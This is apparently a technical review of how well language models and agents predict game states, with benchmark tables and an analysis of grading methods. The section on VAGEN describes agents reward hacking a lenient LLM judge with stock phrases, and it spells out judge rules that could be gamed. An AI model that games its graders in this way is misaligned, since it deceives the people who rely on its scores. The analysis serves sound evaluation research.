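| Model | One move, position given | One move from the opening | Five moves from the opening | Ten moves from the opening | List of legal moves |
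|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.6 | 86.3 | 73.4 | 70.3 | 83.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.6 | 67.9 | 59.1 | 50.7 | 69.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 80.6 | 34.7 | 38.9 | 35.1 | 71.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.3 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 0.9 | 14.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model from Google, predicted almost every next state correctly when given the position. None of the 35 games is Sokoban, but three are mazes with moving characters. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, predicted every next state in those three correctly. In chess, the three stronger models scored between 80% and 85%. The models differed most in less familiar games. In qyshinsu, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B each scored 10%.

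Llama 3.3 70B's low scores may reflect the test conditions as much as its knowledge. The other three models can reason at length before they answer. Llama 3.3 70B can't reason privately, and the prompt forbade explanations, so it had to write the next state directly.

The basic task uses only legal moves, so it doesn't test cases like a blocked push. Having models list the legal moves partly fills that gap, because a correct list must leave out the actions the rules forbid. The three stronger models all did worse on this task than on predicting the next state, so a model can predict what a move will do without being able to reliably identify which moves are legal. In chess, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a complete and correct list 15% of the time, and the other models never did.

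Scores also fell when the models had to find the opening position themselves, even with only one move to apply. GPT-OSS 120B's score fell from 80.6% to 34.7%, and was almost the same after ten moves, at 35.1%. This model's difficulty was therefore mainly in setting up the first position, a task close to state estimation, and much less in following the moves. However, the two tasks use different positions, which may account for part of the drop.

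Two small checkers games account for 5.7 of the 9.3 points that Gemini 2.5 Pro lost on average, because of a peculiarity in their rules. The opening position contains facts about both the black and the white squares, but the rules carry over only the black ones, so the white squares should disappear from the description after one move. Świechowski and colleagues found that models often kept them. In both games, Gemini 2.5 Pro got every next state right when it had the position, and none right after one move from the opening.

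Keeping the white squares is wrong under the rules as written, but sensible in real checkers, where the board doesn't disappear. The researchers saw a similar error in a trading game called farmers, whose description omits the common-sense rule that a player who buys one kind of goods loses the kind they held before. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the description contained mistakes, it pointed out the omission, but it still applied the missing rule when predicting the next state. This kind of error shows knowledge of how such games usually work but a failure to follow the rules in the prompt, which is one reason to repeat such tests with renamed symbols.

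In another task, the models had to choose five legal moves themselves and predict the result. Average scores were lower than with supplied moves, partly because an illegal move made the whole answer wrong. On a Rubik's Cube, however, GPT-OSS 120B correctly predicted the result of 10% of the supplied sequences and 90% of its own. It may have chosen turns that undo each other or are otherwise easy to follow. The two tasks would lead to opposite conclusions about whether the model can simulate the cube.

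### Following a board through many events

When the tester gives only the opening position and a list of moves, the model has to do state estimation and transition prediction together, so a mistake about one move also gives it the wrong state for predicting the next. On the worked board, a model that misses the first push will still place the box at (3,2). When the player later moves right from (4,1), the model will predict that nothing is in the way.

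*Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on this kind of tracking. Each model received a grid, the rules and a list of up to 64 events, and had to return the complete final grid without tools. An event might recolour a connected patch of cells, reflect a rectangle, or slide every piece of one kind until something stops it. Each list used one of eight families of operations, mixed with instructions to set a single cell to a given value.

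The grids had two, three or four dimensions and about 250 cells. The prompt listed the coordinates and value of every occupied cell instead of drawing the grid, so the models didn't have to count columns. In the control condition, there were no events to apply and the models only had to repeat the grid. This separates failures to read or write a grid from failures to predict. The table gives the percentage of final grids that were exactly right, out of 192 at each length.

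| Model | 0 events | 1 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 95.3 | 75.5 | 45.3 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 100.0 | 71.4 | 47.4 | 31.8 | 18.2 | 7.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100.0 | 77.1 | 17.2 | 9.4 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 97.9 | 78.1 | 16.1 | 5.7 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| GLM-5 | 99.5 | 50.0 | 8.9 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 99.5 | 35.9 | 9.4 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

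GPT-5.4 Mini reproduced nearly every grid it was given but correctly predicted the result of a single event only about a third of the time, so the two abilities can differ widely. A one-event test also misses large differences between models. Claude 5 Sonnet did slightly worse than Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 after one event, but was right almost three times as often after eight.

As the number of events increased, GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong answers more often, and those answers contained more errors. Its median wrong answer had 2 wrong cells after one event, 4 after 16 and 33 after 64, so a typical wrong grid after 16 events was still nearly correct.

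The simplest model of error accumulation assumes that every event carries the same independent risk of a mistake and that no mistake is ever repaired. With a 95% chance of success per event, the chance of getting through 64 events without a mistake would be 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13%. The gap has a more ordinary explanation than GPT-5.6 Sol being better at long sequences than its one-event score suggests, perhaps because it checks its work.

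If some tasks are easier than others, the average success rate after many events will be higher than the average one-event rate implies. Suppose a model never fails on half the tasks and has a 90% chance of success per event on the other half, so its average one-event score is 95%. After 64 events it will still get all of the easy tasks right and almost none of the hard ones, for an average of about 50%, whereas 0.95⁶⁴ is only about 4%. In general, if p is the success rate per event on a task, the average of p⁶⁴ over tasks is at least the 64th power of the average p.

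GPT-5.6 Sol's results fit this pattern. Of its 25 correct answers after 64 events, 16 came from recolouring connected patches and 8 from an operation like a move in the game 2048, which slides numbers to one side and merges equal neighbours. On the other six families combined, it got 1 answer right out of 144 (0.7%), well below the 4% that independent errors would predict. The decline in accuracy should also slow once the model is failing most of the hard tasks and its remaining correct answers are mainly on easy ones. The model lost about 6% of its remaining correct answers with each additional event between 8 and 16 events, and about 2.5% between 32 and 64.

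The lists also mix full operations with easier events that only set one cell. The first event in every list is a full operation, so the 95% figure comes entirely from those. In a list of 64, between 12 and 32 events are the easier kind. The number-sliding task has the most, at 32, which may help explain why it was one of the two tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could still do.

Some mistakes may also disappear when a later event overwrites the cell that was wrong. But a model usually can't ignore the early events and still get the final grid right. Xu and colleagues ran a program that followed all the single-cell instructions but skipped every full operation in the first half of the list. It reached the right final grid in only 3 of the 192 cases with 64 events.

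We therefore can't tell from accuracy after 64 events whether a model tracked the grid correctly after each event. Accuracy also depends on whether the model finishes its answer. Claude 5 Sonnet returned an invalid or empty answer in 134 of 192 cases at that length, and 14 of the 58 valid grids were exactly right. The limit of 128,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together may have contributed, since writing out a half-full grid of 256 cells after each of 64 events would use much of it. The prompt also included an instruction to keep deliberation brief.

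These scores probably understate how well the same models would track a Sokoban board. In two dimensions, GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 94% of cases after 8 events and 77% after 16, compared with 59% and 27% in four dimensions. It also did better when each event involved fewer cells. In one family, an event recalculates the values of a group of connected cells from their neighbours. On flat grids, the model got 5 of 8 answers right after 64 of these events when the groups had about 6 cells, and none when they had about 12 or 30. The worked board has 36 cells, and a push changes only three of them. However, GPT-5.6 Sol got no answers right after 64 events with the sliding operation, which is the one most like movement in Sokoban, though half of its answers had fewer than ten wrong cells.

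Xu and colleagues collected the models' answers in September 2026. They did not test GPT-6.1 or Gemini 3.8 Flash, which read printed boards almost without error in GridProbe, so current models may do better than their results show.

### Tracking a chess game with different architectures

A network's architecture may affect how well it tracks a state, but this effect is hard to study in commercial language models because they also differ in size and training. *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) compared architectures by training small networks from scratch on 10 million games from the chess site Lichess. Each network receives the moves one at a time, each as a starting square and a destination, and is never given the board. After every move it must output the complete state: the contents of all 64 squares, whose turn it is, which castling and en passant moves remain possible, and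 two move counters. The state counts as correct only if all 75 labels are right.

One of the networks was a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, which looks back over all the earlier moves at every step. The other three, called SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet, are recurrent. They keep a memory h of fixed size and update it after each move x, roughly as

hₜ = A(xₜ) hₜ₋₁ + b(xₜ)

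The form of the matrix A limits what the memory can record. If A is diagonal, it only rescales each number in the memory, and a product of diagonal matrices is the same in any order. But in board games, the order of moves matters. On the worked board, Down then Left and Left then Down both take the player to (3,1), but only the first moves the box, from (3,2) to (4,2). The three recurrent networks use matrices that can also mix the numbers in the memory or flip their signs.

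Walker and Lyons tested the networks on human games and on games of random legal moves. The random games reach positions that are rare in human play, so knowing common openings helps little. They are also much longer, averaging about 328 single-player moves compared with 69 for the human games, so the researchers made a second random set cut to the lengths of the human games. The table shows the percentage of states that the networks got exactly right.

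| Architecture | Human games, about 8 million parameters | Random games cut to human length, about 8 million | Human games, largest networks | Random games cut to human length, largest networks | Full random games, largest networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 74.4 | 39.1 | Over 99.9 | 97.4 | 72.9 |
| SLiCE | 96.6 | 74.7 | Over 99.9 | 96.6 | 73.5 |
| Mamba-3 | 98.1 | 81.6 | Over 99.9 | 99.0 | 81.1 |
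| Gated DeltaNet | 99.1 | 88.4 | Over 99.9 | 98.7 | 61.2 |

At 8 million parameters, every recurrent network did far better than the Transformer. The largest networks, with 35 to 43 million parameters, were all nearly perfect on human games, and on the shortened random games the Transformer outperformed SLiCE. This experiment is therefore evidence that recurrent networks have an advantage at small sizes, but not that there is a fixed limit on what a Transformer can track at these game lengths. Simpler versions of SLiCE and Mamba did worse on the shortened random games at every size. This suggests that the form of the update matters, although the versions also differed in number of parameters.

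All four networks were less accurate on longer games. On full random games, the largest Mamba-3 gave the exact state 96% of the time between moves 80 and 100, 46% between moves 320 and 340, and never between moves 500 and 520, though 97% of its individual labels were still right at that point.

Some of these failures involve the move counters rather than the pieces. In positions from full random games, the largest Gated DeltaNet got all 64 squares right 87% of the time, more than the Transformer or SLiCE, but got both move counters right only 66% of the time. Human games rarely last long enough to train a network on the higher move numbers, so it may have tracked the board correctly but miscounted the moves.

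Errors also tend to occur in the same games. On the shortened random games, the largest Mamba-3 got 99.0% of states right. It tracked 89% of the games without a mistake, compared with the roughly half expected if its errors had been independent. The remaining games had about six wrong states each. This pattern would be expected if a network that misplaces a piece often carries the mistake forward until a later move removes it.

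Walker and Lyons gave their networks the true state after every move during training. Their results show what each architecture can learn from this direct supervision, but not whether a language model trained only to continue text would learn to track the board.

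## How grading methods change the result

For most of the predicted-state scores so far, an answer counted as right only if the whole state was right. Other researchers give credit for each correct cell or fact, or ask a language model whether a description in words is accurate. The choice of method can determine whether a model seems to know the rules. A program that only repeats the old board can score 92% when each correct cell earns credit, but zero when the whole state must be right.

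### One move, three wrong answers

The first move on the worked board, Down, pushes the box from (3,2) to (4,2) and changes three of the 36 cells. Suppose three models get the resulting board wrong. One repeats the old board, one moves the player but leaves out the box, and one gets the push right but draws the target at (4,4), one cell too far to the right.

| Grading method | Old board repeated | Box lost | Target misplaced |
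|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cell accuracy | 91.7% | 97.2% | 94.4% |
| Accuracy on changed cells | 0% | 66.7% | 100% |
| Accuracy on unchanged cells | 100% | 100% | 93.9% |
| F1 over positions | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| F1 over relations | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Judge that accepts one correct relation | Can pass | Can pass | Can pass |

Exact match gives all three answers the same score, and the other methods differ on which answer scores highest. Cell accuracy and F1 over positions are both highest for the answer in which the box has vanished. F1 over relations is perfect for the answer with the misplaced target. Accuracy on changed cells best shows which answers applied the push rule, but it doesn't penalise the misplaced target.

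To define these scores, let E be the set of cells that a predicted board gets wrong, out of N cells. Exact match over n questions is

EM = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ, where yᵢ = 1 if Eᵢ is empty and 0 otherwise

and the cell accuracy of one board is

CA = 1 − |E| / N

In *Grid-Bench*, Xu and colleagues also divide the cells into a set C, whose contents differ between the old board and the true new one, and a set U, whose contents are the same in both. The accuracy on each set is

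A_C = 1 − |E ∩ C| / |C|  and  A_U = 1 − |E ∩ U| / |U|

Cell accuracy is the weighted average of the two:

CA = (|C| / N) A_C + (|U| / N) A_U

For this push, the weights are 3/36 and 33/36, so leaving cells alone counts eleven times as much as predicting the change.

### The copy baseline

A model that repeats the old board has A_C = 0 and A_U = 1, so its cell accuracy, called the copy baseline, is |U| / N. On the worked board, this baseline is 92% for a push, 94% for a free move, which changes two cells, and 100% for a blocked push. On a 10 by 10 board, it would be 97% for a push. Leaving out the walls, which never change, lowers the worked board's baseline for a push to 8 out of 11, or 73%.

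Testers can remove the baseline from the score by measuring how much of the remaining distance to a perfect board the model covers:

(CA − |U| / N) / (1 − |U| / N) = 1 − |E| / |C|

This score is 0 for the repeated board, 2/3 for the lost box and 1/3 for the misplaced target. It is negative when the model makes more mistakes than there were changes in the move. It is undefined for a blocked push, where the right answer is to copy the board, so testers need to score those questions separately.

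In *Grid-Bench*, Xu and colleagues found that some models recovered many changes that copying would miss, even after long lists of events. Counting wrong cells also revealed differences between models that exact match did not. After eight events, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 had similar exact-match scores, but on the 84 grids where both gave a valid but wrong answer, the median number of wrong cells was 14 for Kimi K2.5 and 67 for MiniMax M2.5.

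Xu and colleagues count a missing or unreadable grid as a failure in exact match but leave it out of the cell accuracy average. A model that gives no readable answer for its hardest grids therefore loses exact-match points but may raise its cell accuracy.

### Grading facts instead of cells

F1 compares the set of facts in an answer, G, with the set of true facts, F. Precision is the share of the stated facts that are true, recall is the share of the true facts that the answer states, and F1 combines them:

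P = |F ∩ G| / |G|,  R = |F ∩ G| / |F|,  F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The score depends on which facts the tester counts. If they are the positions of the player, box and target, the repeated board has one of three right and scores 0.33. Adding the 25 walls raises its score to 0.93.

If the facts are relations between objects, the repeated board scores 0.67, because the push changes only the relation between the box and the target, which are now in the same row.

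If a model describes the old board by saying "The box is below the player", and the statement is also true of the new board, a grader who checks it only against the new board will count it as a correct prediction.

### The judge in VAGEN

In *VAGEN*, Wang and colleagues reward their agent for correctly describing the current board and predicting the next one. They first tried to compute this reward with CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, but CLIP was not sensitive enough to fine spatial and geometric detail, so the rewards were unreliable. This insensitivity is a serious fault in a board game, where "the box is above the player" and "the box is below the player" differ by one word but describe opposite positions.

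Wang and colleagues replaced CLIP with an LLM judge, GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from OpenAI. In Sokoban, the game program turns the true positions into sentences such as "box0 is above and at the same column as the player". The judge compares the agent's text with these sentences and answers yes or no. The description and the prediction each earn half a point for a yes. Judging used about 23 million tokens for each of the two games, which may be why they chose a cheap model.

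Their printed instructions are lenient. A Sokoban answer must state at least one relation between two objects, and what it states must be correct, but it needn't cover every relation. It can also give only part of a direction. In one of the instructions' examples, the box is above and to the right of the player, and "The box is above the player" is accepted.

After the move Down on the worked board, the target is below and to the right of the player, so a model that guesses one of the four directions at random for the target has a 50% chance of passing. A model that placed the player and the box at random on the eleven open cells would have a 1 in 110 chance of matching the true board.

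The instructions also favour answers that state fewer relations, because one wrong direction can make an otherwise correct answer fail. If a model gets each relation right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it passes 80% of the time when it states one relation and 51% of the time when it states all three.

For FrozenLake, the answer must give the goal's position relative to the player. The judge's instructions mention holes at the start, but the decision rule at the end covers only the goal. The instructions also confusingly list "player is right to the target" as an example of a sentence without a direction, while treating "box is right of target" as a valid relation. A small judge model following these rules might reject correct answers as well as accept poor ones.

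### When winning counts as predicting

Some of the rules pass a prediction because the agent played well, regardless of the prediction's content. The judge must immediately accept a prediction if the box and the target are in the same position in Sokoban, or if the player is at the goal in FrozenLake.

Suppose that an agent's predictions meet the judge's ordinary standard 40% of the time, and let w be the share of turns that end with the box on the target. The judge will pass

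w + (1 − w) × 0.4

of the predictions. If training raises w from 10% to 50%, the pass rate goes up from 46% to 70%, although the agent has become no better at predicting.

The Sokoban rule also doesn't specify whether the box must be on the target in the true state or the predicted one. If the judge uses the predicted state, an agent can pass every time by predicting that the box is on the target.

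The other FrozenLake rule accepts an answer if its direction "aligns with needed movement". Suppose the agent predicts that the player will move right on Gymnasium's standard lake, but the player moves down from (0,0) to (1,0). The false prediction passes because the goal is still to the player's right, and under the printed rule "moving right is correct" for a player to the left of the goal.

This rule tests the agent's policy, specifically whether it intends to move in a sensible direction. An agent that has learned to head for the goal can satisfy the rule without knowing what a move does. The judged score and the success rate will then rise together during training, and readers might conclude that better prediction caused better play.

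These rules weaken any claim about the agent's world model that rests on the judge's verdicts. They don't inflate the success rates in *VAGEN*, because the game program decides whether the agent has won.

### The phrases that agents learned

Wang and colleagues print examples of what their agents wrote early and late in training, next to the true states. Early answers vary a lot and are often muddled. Late in FrozenLake training, the agents repeatedly write "The player will be at the position of the gift" (the gift is the picture that marks the goal). In one example the player is at the goal, but in another the goal is still above and to the right of the player.

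That sentence is true exactly when the agent reaches the goal, so rewarding it is mostly a second reward for winning. Another late answer correctly puts the gift on the left but also says there is a hole on the right. The decision rule would pass this answer even though the list of true facts contains no hole.

In Sokoban, the agent settled on a template in which the player moves left or right and pushes the box in the same direction "to the target". In both printed examples, the target is directly above the box, so a sideways push couldn't have moved the box onto it.

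Wang and colleagues describe generic answers that satisfy the judge as reward hacking, meaning that the agent earns the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. They saw it most clearly in agents trained with a method that assigns credit turn by turn, which makes training better at finding whatever answers the judge rewards.

A fixed template doesn't prove this by itself, because agents trained without the judge's reward also drifted towards short, uniform sentences. Some of the wording may also come from the agent's instructions. The sample prediction in the FrozenLake prompt is "The player will reach the target", and the Sokoban sample has the box and target ending up in the same place, so an agent that imitates the samples will start out predicting success.

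The FrozenLake prompt also describes the tiles as slippery, although Wang and colleagues turned slipping off. An agent that relied on this description would have good reason to keep its predictions vague.

### The repair

To stop the agent from gaming the grading, Wang and colleagues use a language model only to convert the agent's text into a dictionary of objects and relations. A program then compares this dictionary with the true one and computes F1. A second program tracks the agent's most frequent sentences. In Sokoban, it subtracts 0.1 from the reward if an answer repeats one of these sentences and the answer has an F1 below 0.7.

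When a program makes the comparison, the judge can no longer excuse a bad answer. F1 also removes the advantage of reporting very little. If there are three relations to report, an answer that gives only one, correctly, scores 0.5, which is below the threshold. The penalty does not apply to repeated sentences that are correct, which is sensible because similar boards should have similar descriptions.

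The threshold still makes it safer for an agent to leave out facts it is unsure about. If the true dictionary has three facts, a prediction with two correct facts and one wrong one scores 0.67, while a prediction with only the two correct facts scores 0.80. An agent that reports the player and the target correctly but never mentions the box would therefore stay above the threshold, even though the box is the hardest to predict.

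Extraction can also go wrong, because a model still has to interpret imprecise sentences. Wang and colleagues describe the fix but don't quantify how much gaming it prevented. The sentence about the gift could still earn credit on turns the agent wins, though it would earn less on turns the agent loses.

### A large judge that rewarded empty predictions

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) provides evidence that judges larger than GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, also make these mistakes. The paper trains language models to predict the next observation in text environments, including the household tasks of ALFWorld and the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench. Its main method uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A prediction earns the reward if its vector is close enough to that of the real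 observation.

For comparison, the researchers replaced this reward with the judgment of Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, which was given the real observation and was far larger than the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models being trained. They also trained a version that was rewarded only for using the correct format. The table shows the percentage of tasks each version solved after training.

| Reward for predictions | ALFWorld | τ²-bench |
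|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Correct format only | 15.1 | 32.2 |
| Judge, yes or no | 14.5 | 31.3 |
| Judge, score from 0 to 1 | 3.6 | 33.7 |
| Embedding similarity | 32.6 | 38.8 |

Training with the yes-or-no judge helped about as little as rewarding correct formatting. On ALFWorld, training with the partial-credit judge made the model much worse. These figures measure how well the models acted, so they are indirect evidence about the judge. But the large gain from embedding similarity shows that the models could learn something useful from the same task under a better reward.

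In one of the printed examples, the judge wrongly gave a prediction full marks, although its instructions required all the important information to be present. The action was to go to a countertop. The model predicted that the next observation would describe the contents of the countertop or mention anything special about it. The real observation listed an apple, bread, knives, a potato and several other things.

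The prediction would be just as true of any other countertop, so rewarding it teaches the model nothing about where things are, although the model may have had no way to predict what was on this one. An embedding reward probably favours guessing a list of likely kitchen objects, because such a list resembles the real observation more closely than a remark about what the observation will contain.

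In Sokoban, the board and the rules determine every cell, so predictions don't need to be vague. Embedding similarity would probably still grade them badly, because "The box is at (3,2)" and "The box is at (4,2)" are almost the same text, and the grader's whole task is to tell such sentences apart.

### Checking the judge

*GLOBEBENCH* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) reports several checks of a judge's accuracy. The benchmark has 1,632 tasks from programming, business software, games, science and dialogue. In each task, a model reads a history and a final action, then predicts how the environment will respond. The researchers get the true response by running the action.

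A judge model grades only the answers that fixed rules can't decide. A program first parses each answer. It passes answers that have the same structure and values as the true response, and fails those with a wrong value, a missing field or an invented one. GPT-5.6 Terra, a model from OpenAI, grades the rest, such as answers that give the result of a game in different words. Terra isn't told which model wrote the answer. It grades meaning and format separately, and only meaning counts towards the score.

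On 130 borderline answers, Terra agreed with the researchers' provisional decisions 79.2% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the backup judge, agreed 74.6% of the time. On a similar set of 131 decisions, Terra agreed 86.3% of the time, compared with 65.6% for the best setup with a Gemini model. Saban and colleagues ran these checks with an earlier version of the judge's instructions.

Terra and Sol agreed on 96.2% of the 1,570 answers that both graded. That set may have been easier than the borderline cases, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. The two judges come from the same company and may well make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

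A judge that gets one in five hard cases wrong is tolerable if few answers reach it. If a tenth of all answers reached it, about 2% of all verdicts would be wrong. That would hardly affect a comparison between GPT-6 Astra, which solved 49.6% of the tasks, and Grok 4.6, which solved 28.1%. It could matter a lot if the verdicts were used as a training reward, because training would push the model towards answers that the judge wrongly accepts.

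Saban and colleagues also tested whether Terra accepted correct answers. They asked it to rate the true responses from 1 to 5 on four qualities, without showing it the expected answer for the first two. It rated 392 of 1,627 responses below 4 on at least one quality, mostly on consistency with the history. Six human annotators rated 78 of the same responses. Terra rated nine of these below 4 for consistency, but every annotator gave all nine a 5.

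In five of the nine cases, Terra recalculated a value from the history and got a different result. Saban and colleagues replayed the database commands for two of these cases and found that the true response was right and Terra was wrong. A judge that has to work out the state itself can make the same tracking mistakes as the models it grades.

Once Terra had the expected answer, it gave every response full marks for the correct outcome. This is little evidence of good judgment, because Terra was comparing the expected answer with itself.

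A judge's access to information may matter more than its capability. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had three judges look for unsupported claims in text, with and without the source documents. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the judges scored 0.57 to 0.59 without the sources and 0.78 to 0.80 with them, so the weakest judge with the sources did better than the strongest without them. In a board game, the equivalent of the source is the true board, which the game program can always supply. But VAGEN's judge and the judge that accepted the empty countertop prediction both had this kind of information, so supplying it isn't enough to ensure correct grading.

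### What exact match gets wrong

Researchers use judges because exact match can reject correct answers. A program that compares text character by character will reject a correct board that uses dots for floor or has an extra blank line. It will also reject a correct position that counts rows and columns from 1 instead of 0.

Even strong models often return answers in the wrong format. In *GLOBEBENCH*, Saban and colleagues required many answers in JSON, a standard format for structured data. Claude Opus 5.5 returned readable JSON in 80% of its answers to these questions, and GPT-6 Sol in 73%. In most of the remaining answers, the model either declined in prose or wrapped the JSON in formatting marks. A strict comparison would reject a correct answer because of these marks, but a program can remove them first, without a judge.

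Exact match also gives a nearly right answer the same score as a useless one. In the general game playing test, leftover white squares in two checkers games accounted for more than half of the points Gemini 2.5 Pro lost. Long tasks in *GLOBEBENCH* have the same weakness, because one wrong value makes the whole answer count as wrong.

The rules for grading missing or extra fields can change how open-weight and closed models compare. Among the failed answers in *GLOBEBENCH*, 58% of those from open-weight models contained a wrong value, compared with 48% of those from closed models. Missing or extra fields were the only errors in 16% of open-weight models' failures and 32% of closed models' failures. A more forgiving rule about fields would therefore help closed models more.

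The score also depends on how refusals are counted. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 675 of the 1,632 tasks, nearly always because the provider's filters treated them as a cybersecurity risk. It scored 26.4% with refusals counted as failures and would have scored 44.9% with them excluded. The higher figure can't be fairly compared with other models' scores, because those scores include the tasks that Opus refused. The lower figure is a better measure of whether the model can serve as a simulator than of what it knows.

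The best argument for using a judge is that people and models can describe the same board in many ways. "The box is directly under the player" and "the player stands just above the box" mean the same thing, but a simple text comparison would not match them. Forcing the agent to write coordinates makes grading easier, but it may affect the ability the tester wants to measure. In *VAGEN*, agents that wrote coordinates solved far fewer Sokoban puzzles than agents that wrote sentences.

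Requiring exact wording can also do harm in training. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, a model fine-tuned to reproduce each ALFWorld observation word for word solved only 2.8% of the tasks. The paper argues that such training rewards exact wording over meaning. The training also included no reasoning text, so exact wording may not be the only cause of the low score.

These are good reasons to let a model judge recognise paraphrases, but they don't justify accepting an answer as a correct prediction of the board when it gets only one relation right. The judge can translate a sentence into facts without also deciding how many correct facts are enough.

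### What a sound test would report

For Sokoban and FrozenLake without slipping, the main score should be exact match on the parsed state, so that list order and the choice of floor symbol don't affect the result. Missing and unreadable answers should count as failures, with their number given separately. Evaluations should also report accuracy on changed and unchanged cells separately, the typical number of wrong cells in a wrong answer, and the copy baseline's score on the same questions.

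Graders should report results separately for free moves, wall collisions, pushes and blocked pushes. They should grade a winning move like any other, because a model can be wrong about the board on the turn it wins.

If the answers are in words, a language model can extract the facts and a program can compare them with the game's own record. The tester should publish the list of facts that count, and report precision and recall as well as F1, since a model can raise its precision by leaving facts out. People should check a sample of the extractions, including some from deliberately bad answers, such as a description of the board before the move, a true sentence that would fit any board, and a prediction that a failing move will succeed. The tester should report the rates of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers separately, because wrongly accepting answers does more damage when the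 judge is used for training.

Saban and colleagues check their questions in two ways. They discard any task that a simple shortcut can solve, and where they pair two nearly identical actions, they confirm that the correct answers differ when they should. On the worked board, a tester could pair Down with Right from the starting position. A lenient judge would accept "the box is below the player" as an answer for both moves, although Down pushes the box and Right runs into a wall.

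A tester can check for stock phrases by grading each prediction against the true state of a different board. Predictions that pass nearly as often on the wrong board as on the right one carry little information about the right one. For example, on Gymnasium's standard FrozenLake map, "the goal is to the right of the player" is true from 10 of the 11 safe cells other than the goal.

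## Tests that separate rule use from pattern matching

A complete lookup table would predict every board correctly without applying the push rule, so no test of behaviour could distinguish it from a model that uses the rules. But complete tables quickly become enormous. The worked board needs 440 entries, while an open 8 by 8 floor with four boxes needs about 152 million, one for each of four actions in about 38 million arrangements of the boxes and player. A lookup table for boards of that size has to be partial, and its predictions for missing entries have to be based on familiar text that looks similar.

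Researchers can test for rule use by changing the moves that led to a familiar position, the names of the objects or the rules, while keeping everything else the same. A model that relies on partial lookup should give different answers when the moves or names are unfamiliar, but keep giving its old answers when the rules change. A model that works out the state and applies the rules should change its answers only when the rules change.

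### Two histories that lead to the same state

With slipping off, a model can be given only a starting cell and a list of moves. On Gymnasium's 4 by 4 Frozen Lake map, Right then Down and Down then Right both lead from (2,1) to (3,2), next to the goal, so the same next moves are safe after either order. The map's usual start would not work here, because both orders end in the hole at (1,1).

A crude lookup that uses only the last move would get this wrong. It treats "Right, Down" and "Down, Right" as different cases, so it may allow a continuation after one and forbid it after the other, although both leave the player at (3,2). It also treats "Right, Down" and "Down, Down" as the same case, although Left is safe from (3,2) but leads into a hole from (3,1), the cell on the bottom edge where "Down, Down" leaves the player.

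Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned these two kinds of mistake into scores. L_W(q) is the set of valid continuations from state q, and L_m(s) is the set that model m accepts after history s. On the lake, a continuation is valid if the player never falls into a hole and makes no moves after reaching the goal. The model accepts a continuation if it gives each move a probability above a threshold, which was 0.01 in the main experiments.

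The model's boundary between two histories, B_m(s₁, s₂), is the set of continuations that the model accepts after s₁ but rejects after s₂, each ending at the first move where the two results differ. B_W(q₁, q₂) is the same set for the game states q₁ and q₂, computed from the true rules.

Compression precision uses pairs of histories that lead to the same state. A pair scores 1 if B_m is empty and 0 otherwise. Distinction uses pairs that lead to different states, and has two scores:

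precision = |B_m ∩ (L_W(q₁) \ L_W(q₂))| / |B_m|

recall = |B_W ∩ (L_m(s₁) \ L_m(s₂))| / |B_W|

Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that the model makes. The last-move lookup has zero recall for "Right, Down" and "Down, Down" because it doesn't distinguish between them.

Checking only the next move would miss many errors. From (2,1), "Right, Up, Up" takes the player to (0,2), where all four moves are safe, just as they are at (3,2). A test needs two moves to tell these cells apart, such as "Left, Left", which is safe from (0,2) but fatal from (3,2). Vafa and colleagues give a more extreme example, a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows in which the players simply fill the board. A program that ignores the board and picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states.

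### Results on maps, Othello and logic puzzles

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. One network learned from shortest routes, one from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and one from random walks. All three chose a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time. The last column of the table shows how often a network still produced a valid route when each of its turns had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random legal one. All figures are percentages.

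| Training routes | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10 | 35 | 20 | 99 | 8 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 5 | 37 | 24 | 96 | 3 |
| Random walks | 50 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 100 |

The first two networks gave reliable directions only along routes like those in their training data. Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map that best fitted the random-walk network's directions, and even that map contained impossible streets.

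In Othello, the training data mattered even more. A network trained on championship games had a compression precision of 0%, while one trained on synthetic games scored 98%. When a tenth of their moves were replaced with random legal ones, the first network completed a legal game 5% of the time and the second 97%. The two had scored about equally on earlier tests. So a transformer can learn from move lists alone to treat a board consistently, but expert games may be poor training data for learning the rules, because experts avoid most of the positions the rules allow.

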